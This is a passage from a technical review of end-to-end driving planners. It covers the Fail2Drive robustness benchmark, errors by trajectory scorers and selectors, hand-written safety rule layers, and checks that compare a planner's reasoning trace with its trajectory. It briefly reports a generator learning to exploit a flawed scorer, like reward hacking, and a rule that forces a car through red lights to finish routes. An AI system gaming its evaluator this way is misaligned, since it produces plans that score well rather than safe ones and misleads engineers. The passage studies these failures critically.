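Most of the benefit seems to come from closed-loop training. The single-trajectory version scored 18.6 when trained in Gigapixel by plain imitation. Training it with DAgger, with one learning car among replayed traffic, raised the score to 30.1, and letting the planner drive every vehicle added another 3.1 points. The single-trajectory version also gained 7.1 points on the second stage of the EPDMS test, which starts from displaced positions, but lost 4.3 on the first.

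Self-play made the standard version worse in HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash. It scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the imitation-trained DrivoR. Rowe and colleagues found that DrivoR drove fast enough to escape those vehicles, while the self-play planner gave way and got stuck. The self-play planner's collisions happened at an average speed of 1.95 metres a second, compared with 5.27 for DrivoR, so its crashes may have been less severe despite the lower score.

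A simulator that represents objects as boxes can train a planner to recover from a bad position, but it contains no debris, odd obstacles or bad weather. *Pictura* (2026) trains a planner without a teacher, using self-play directly on simple rendered views. The difference between those views and real camera images remains an unsolved problem.

### Fail2Drive

To measure what happens when the world itself changes, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic. One uses a standard CARLA situation, and the other adds a change that the planners had not met in training. The changes fall into 17 classes in four groups:

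- **Irrelevant objects**, such as roadworks in another lane, which the car should ignore.
- **Unfamiliar reasons to steer**, such as a car parked at an odd angle.
- **Unfamiliar reasons to slow down**, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.
- **Unfamiliar behaviour**, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

| Planner | Input | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Fall in points | Relative fall |
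|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| ORION (vision-language) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo (vision-language) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
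| Rule-based expert | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8 percent in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points.

A small fall in performance can reflect a low starting point. ORION lost the least, but it had already failed on almost half of the standard routes, and it still did worse on the changed routes than SimLingo, whose performance fell much more. UniAD's result for steering around unfamiliar obstacles, a combined measure of driving score and success rate, rose by 84 percent, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

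The expert's result shows that the changed routes are solvable, but it is not a fair standard for the planners, because the expert reads the simulator's true state and Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new situations. They limit their claims to simulation. A planner trained on CARLA's small set of objects may have picked up habits that it would not learn from varied real data. The results for single classes are less certain than the averages, because each of the 17 classes has only about six of the 100 pairs.

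### Blocked roads and printed walls

The four strongest learned planners (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0) coped fairly well with unfamiliar reasons to slow down. Their combined score fell by 7.2 percent on average in those situations, but by 53.6 percent in situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour.

In one such class of scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the obstacle disappears. TF++'s score fell the least, by 26.7 percent, while PlanT's fell by 69.5 percent. TF++ still failed to stop reliably. In one run it detected the vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and the car hit the vehicle.

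In another class, a wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four planners' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. On a route with a plain wall, it tried to go around the wall and crashed. TF++ also drove into the walls, although a photograph of a road does not register as open road on its lidar.

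These drops in score overstate the effect of an unfamiliar appearance. The standard route paired with a blocked road or a wall has no obstacle, so a score near 100 there only means that the planner could follow an empty road. CARLA's training situations contain only obstacles that a car can pass, and the comparison shows that the planners had not learned to stop and wait when there is no way through.

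When Gerstenecker and colleagues partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, the planner SimLingo committed stop-sign infractions in 33 percent of runs, up from 6 percent. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which the CARLA simulator penalises. Covering the signs did not affect the other three planners.

### What PlanT's failures say about perception

PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall, although the simulator gives it each object's position. If the printed wall was among those objects, the photograph cannot have hidden it from the planner. Poor perception therefore cannot fully explain failures in unfamiliar situations, and better cameras or detectors would not be enough to fix them.

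PlanT seems to have learned to react to particular arrangements of objects rather than to whether the road was clear. It scored 100 at standard roadworks, but zero when the traffic cones were removed and the large warning sign was left in place. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line as it would around roadworks, although the mailbox blocked nothing.

Perception may still contribute to the other planners' failures. TF++ detected no object at all where some large obstacles were clearly visible in its lidar data. HiP-AD detected animals more often when they had visible, human-like legs. PlanT's results show that planning can fail without perception errors, but not what share of a camera-based planner's failures comes from planning alone.

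### Whether vision-language pretraining helped

Fail2Drive provides little evidence that general knowledge from text and images helps in unfamiliar situations. SimLingo had the largest drop among the sensor-based planners, and both vision-language planners succeeded on fewer changed routes than HiP-AD and TF++. When pedestrians were walking along the road ahead, SimLingo hit them in 87 percent of runs. Its text output often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the language used in training.

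Later results support this. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a success rate of 68.7 percent on the changed routes for BevAD, a six-camera planner trained without language data. BridgeDrive, which has lidar, reached 75.0 percent, though it too lost 20 points from the standard routes. The paper's own planner, which adds to SimLingo a small network that decides when to generate text, reached 59.0 percent, four points more than SimLingo.

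None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining, because the planners also differ in sensors, training data and design. Measuring that effect would require training the same planner with and without the pretrained model. Still, the results suggest that pretraining alone is not enough when all the later driving training comes from a narrow set of situations.

### Practice that carried over to new situations

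After Zhong and colleagues retrained SimLingo on its own near-collisions, its success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes rose from 55.0 to 66.0 percent, while its success rate on the standard routes hardly changed. Its combined score for unfamiliar behaviour rose from 31.2 to 62.0. The planner now slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, although its training routes included none. Training against accumulated error can therefore also help with unfamiliar situations, perhaps because a planner trained on near-collisions learns to brake for any obstacle.

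The retrained planner scored worse where it should have ignored an object, at 80.7 instead of 86.8. It may have become more cautious in general, which would be the same trade-off as with RedLight-VLA.

Some of the improvement may come from the newer pretrained model that Zhong and colleagues substituted for SimLingo's before retraining. Their Fail2Drive figures for SimLingo match those that Gerstenecker and colleagues published for the original version, which suggests that the baseline still used the older model. The newer model made no clear difference on Bench2Drive, but it could have a larger effect in unfamiliar situations.

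## How candidate trajectories are chosen and checked

When a planner generates many candidate trajectories, or proposals, the car follows only one of them, so bad candidates can still be rejected. A learned scorer usually chooses the trajectory, and engineers can add separate checks after it. Both the scorer and the checks can fail even when one of the candidates is safe.

### How the scorer chooses

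In CLOVER, the planner by Ang and colleagues, the choice takes three steps:

1. A generator produces 64 proposals from the camera images and the ego state.
2. A scorer, a smaller network, predicts each proposal's NAVSIM subscores.
3. The software puts the predicted subscores into the PDMS formula, and the car follows the proposal with the highest result.

During training, NAVSIM's software supplies the true subscores. These depend on where other road users go next, so when the car is driving, the scorer has to estimate the subscores from current sensor data.

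One overrated proposal is enough to cause a failure. Suppose the scorer correctly gives 0.92 to 59 proposals that stay behind a cyclist, but gives 0.95 to a sixtieth that would hit the cyclist. The car follows the sixtieth. More proposals raise the chance that one of them is excellent, but also the chance that the scorer overrates a bad one. CLOVER's PDMS rose from 93.9 with 32 proposals to 94.5 with 64, then fell slightly to 94.4 with 96.

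CLOVER builds on DrivoR, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes a newer planner of the same general kind. In all three planners, the best proposed trajectory was much better than the chosen one.

| Planner | PDMS of the chosen proposal | PDMS of the best proposal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 99.3 | 5.6 |
| CLOVER | 94.5 | 99.4 | 5.0 |
| *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* | 94.9 | 99.6 | 4.7 |

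No scorer could close the whole gap, because identifying the best proposal requires knowing what other road users did afterwards. Part of the gap also comes from lost progress rather than danger. Still, the proposal chosen by the newest planner scored zero in 2.3 percent of scenes. Because the best proposals averaged 99.6, most of those scenes must have contained a far better one.

### FlowR2A's failures

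FlowR2A shows how selection can fail when most proposals are safe. Li and colleagues trained its generator on thousands of trajectories per scene, each labelled with its simulated scores, so that they could direct it to generate high-scoring plans. Its proposals averaged a PDMS of 89.4, compared with 77.9 for the planner iPad and 60.3 for DiffusionDrive. The worst proposal in each scene averaged 69.3, compared with 20.2 for iPad and 7.5 for DiffusionDrive.

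With proposals this good, the selector mainly improves progress. Choosing among all the proposals instead of taking a single one raised the progress score from 84.2 to 90.1, but the time-to-collision score only from 94.7 to 96.0. The selector also filters out some dangerous plans. The lowest-scoring proposal left the drivable area in about 10 percent of scenes, compared with about 2 percent for the chosen one.

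Li and colleagues show four failures, each with 60 proposals:

- The car hits a vehicle that comes into view only partway through the plan and that the perception network missed.
- The car follows the vehicle ahead too closely.
- The car drifts too near the edge of the road and fails the drivable-area check.
- The selector ranks an unsafe proposal above safe ones.

The FlowR2A paper concludes that perception coverage and the selector are the main limits on the planner's performance, and that the selector is easier to improve. In some scenes, most proposals were safe but the selector picked one of the few that failed. But four chosen examples cannot show how common each failure is. Limited perception coverage may also matter less on the road, where a planner gets new images several times a second, than in NAVSIM, where it plans once.

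Developers can make the selector more cautious without retraining it. When Li and colleagues tripled the weight on time to collision, the time-to-collision score rose from 96.0 to 97.1 and the progress score fell from 90.1 to 88.0.

Scoring each moment separately can also make the car switch back and forth between ways of passing an obstacle. If two plans are almost equally good, the selector may choose one now and the other half a second later. CLOVER passed the check for consistency between successive plans in only 35.0 percent of cases. Ang and colleagues raised this to 75.5 percent by penalising proposals that strayed from the path of a second planner, which outputs only one trajectory.

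### Why scorers misrank

Pass-or-fail checks are hard to learn near their limits because two plans a few centimetres apart can look nearly identical to the scorer, even when one stays on the road and the other leaves it and scores zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that good planners also generate too few borderline plans for a scorer to learn from. They created more of these plans by shifting the human driver's path towards the road edge or the vehicle ahead, in steps from a near miss to a clear violation.

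A new scorer for the planner MeanFuser raised its overall driving score (PDMS) from 89.0 to 89.7, and adding borderline examples raised it by only another 0.2 points. The final version stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but it scored lower on avoiding collisions (98.3, down from 98.6) and on time to collision (93.7, down from 95.0). A scorer can therefore raise the average score while choosing plans that are less safe around other vehicles.

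Scorers also make more mistakes on proposals unlike those they trained on. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* compares scorers from an early and a later stage of training. On the planner's initial proposals, the early scorer's choices averaged 94.4 and the later scorer's 93.9. On refined proposals, the early scorer's choices averaged 93.5 and the later scorer's 94.7.

Ang and colleagues measured CLOVER's ranking errors. When they paired a proposal scoring at least 0.95 with one scoring at most 0.50, the scorer ranked the better one higher 94.7 percent of the time. But an average scene had about 32 proposals above 0.95 and seven below 0.50, so there were many pairs it could misrank. Sometimes it ranked every excellent proposal low. The best of its top 16 proposals averaged 97.3, two points below the best of all 64.

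CLOVER was trained in two stages to correct such errors. First, the generator learned from other good trajectories as well as the human driver's. Training then alternated between refitting the scorer to the true scores of the current proposals and moving the generator towards proposals that the scorer rated highly. The two stages raised the PDMS from 93.7 to 94.5. The best available proposal hardly improved, so nearly all the gain came from choosing better among the proposals. Some of those choices also became easier, because the number of proposals scoring below 0.50 fell from nine per scene to seven.

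When the researchers updated the generator and scorer without alternating between them, the PDMS fell below 10. A generator trained against a flawed scorer can learn to produce trajectories that the scorer overrates, much as a planner can exploit gaps in a reward.

Replacing the scorer's image network with a far larger video model did not solve the problem either. On a fixed set of proposals, it raised the PDMS of the chosen plans only from 92.4 to 92.8. The video model reached 97.7 on the training scenes, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new scenes.

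### Hand-written rules after the planner

A check outside the learned planner does not have to make the same errors as the planner. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unproven controller normally operates the system and a simpler, verified one takes over when safety is at risk. In driving, the check may reject a trajectory, as DriveSafer's map-based filter does, or change the braking and steering commands.

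Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added five rules to TFv6, a planner with cameras, lidar and radar, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. For a red light, the software calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

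v = √(2 × a × d)

Here a is the braking rate and d is the distance to the stop line minus a safety margin. If a is 4 m/s² and d is 20 metres, v is 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h. If the car is going faster than v, it must brake to satisfy the rule. The software then replaces the planner's command with the closest one that satisfies all five rules.

With the rules added, TFv6's success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes rose from 70.7 to 81.3 percent. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 percent. The rules did some harm on familiar routes, where success fell from 93.3 to 92.3 percent on Fail2Drive's standard routes and from 99.0 to 94.8 percent on Bench2Drive. Infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent of routes. The Fail2Drive figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, not the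 researchers' own runs, so part of each difference may come from the test setup.

### InterFuserDVS and the 50-second red light

A rule layer can also contain a rule that makes the car break traffic law. *InterFuserDVS* (Sakhai, Sithu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CARLA planner that combines ordinary cameras and lidar with event cameras, which record changes in brightness. The network also predicts the colour of the traffic light. If it gives red or amber a probability above 0.7, a hand-written rule holds the car at the junction.

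The researchers added a time limit so that a falsely detected red light would not strand the car. After the car has waited 50 seconds, a mode called "Forced Crossover" makes it cross, even if the light really is red.

The car completed every route in the test and ran about one red light per 100 kilometres. Sakhai and colleagues suggest that a rule forcing the car to cross may have caused these violations, but they did not test the planner without that rule. They call it a necessary trade-off for completing routes in simulation. An unfinished route lowers the driving score, so a developer has a reason to prefer an occasional red-light violation to a car that stays stopped.

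InterFuserDVS checks for collisions by comparing the planned path with the predicted positions of other road users, but the network that plans the path also predicts those positions. If the network misses a pedestrian, the check will not detect a collision with that pedestrian.

### Comparing the reasoning trace with the trajectory

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested how well software can compare a vision-language planner's stated decision with its plan. The test used 150 pairs of traces and trajectories that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in AlpaSim.

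The first check was whether each trace described the scene correctly, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the traces failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. Only 16 of the 42 traces about lane changes were acceptable. Of the 100 acceptable traces overall, 26 did not match the trajectory.

To detect such mismatches automatically, the software has to turn a phrase such as "nudge left" into a condition on a list of positions. The researchers tried three methods:

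- **Label matching:** a dictionary of 200 phrases turns the text into standard actions. Thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature do the same for the trajectory, and the software compares the two lists.
- **A judge with raw positions:** an AI model reads the text and the planned positions and speeds, and rates the match from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
- **A judge with lane positions:** the model also receives the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which the software calculates from a detailed map.

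On bends, the lane information is needed to tell whether a trajectory moves the car left or right within its lane. In one case, Alpamayo's output described a nudge left around a bin on a road that curved right. The trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but within the lane the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left.

| Method | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Alarms on safe plans (of 91) |
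|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Raw positions, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane positions, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane positions, Jev 1.14 as judge | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |

The best method caught most mismatches between the text and the plan with few false alarms, but 19 of the 26 mismatched plans were safe. For instance, a car can announce a lane change and then safely stay in its lane. Two of the nine unsafe plans did what the text described; a plan can match "nudge left" and still pass too close to something. If the car braked at every alarm from the best method, 18 of 25 interventions would be unnecessary.

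The table also leaves out the 50 unacceptable traces, which people had removed by hand. Eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set came with those traces, and nobody would be there to screen out such traces in a moving car. Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo makes ten plans a second and only Jev, of the judges that Yu and colleagues timed, came close to that rate. Jev also raised more than five times as many false alarms on matching pairs as Opus did.

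### What a check needs

A map-based check needs a correct map and an accurate position for the car on it. If roadworks have moved the lanes since the area was mapped, the software may reject the temporary lane and approve the closed one. Li and colleagues found that even small gaps between neighbouring areas in NAVSIM's map sometimes make a car on the road appear to be off it. Without a map, comparing the text with the trajectory is much less reliable. With Opus as the judge, false alarms rise from four to 15.

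Rules about lights and road users work only if the system perceives those lights and road users correctly. If it misses a red light, it never applies the rule, and if it misreads a green light as red, it makes the same false stops that RedLight-VLA made more often. A second sensor can help. In Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' tests, radar triggered braking for a painted wall that TFv6 had treated as open road.

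A check that only rejects plans cannot help if every proposal is unsafe. Guidance during generation can create a new plan, as it did for Alpamayo, and *DriveTTO* (2026) searches for plans beyond the original proposals. Because a scorer may miss a good plan or overrate a bad one, the full version of *DriveTTO* uses two scorers and relies on the smaller of their predicted gains.

When the planned path is rejected and no alternative is available, the usual fallback is to stop. When TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, braking was the only permitted command left, and the car waited until time ran out. In a simulator, stopping is better than colliding, but a car that stops in a busy junction or on a motorway can cause a collision.

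### Whether a separate rule layer is needed

Supporters of a rule layer point out that good test results do not guarantee safe driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most published evidence of safety consists of benchmark scores, and predicts that practical systems will need monitoring or limits on the learned planner while it drives. Li and colleagues write that real-world use of FlowR2A would require independent monitoring and human oversight. A rule also gives engineers something to inspect after a failure, which an end-to-end planner often does not. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) goes further, replacing the learned planner with complete textbook planners.

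The argument against hand-written rules is that they failed to cover the variety of real traffic, which is why developers turned to learning. Smirnova and colleagues write that such rules scale poorly, and that filtering trajectories afterwards adds complexity and can cause new failures in unfamiliar conditions. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) states that a strict safety constraint can distort what the planner has learned, while a weak one may not make the driven path safe.

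In the TFv6 results, the five rules helped on the changed routes and did harm on the familiar ones, which does not fit the claim that rules fail first in unfamiliar conditions. In Smirnova and colleagues' benchmark, a planner with added sign rules also obeyed more signs than one trained to follow them, although the simulator gave both planners each sign's meaning. These results favour a small set of rules for hazards that software can define precisely, such as a solid object on the planned path. They offer less support for rules about merging or temporary lanes, where the right action depends on what other drivers do. A separate layer does not guarantee compliance either, since Waymo's system validates its trajectories before driving them and its cars still passed stopped school buses.
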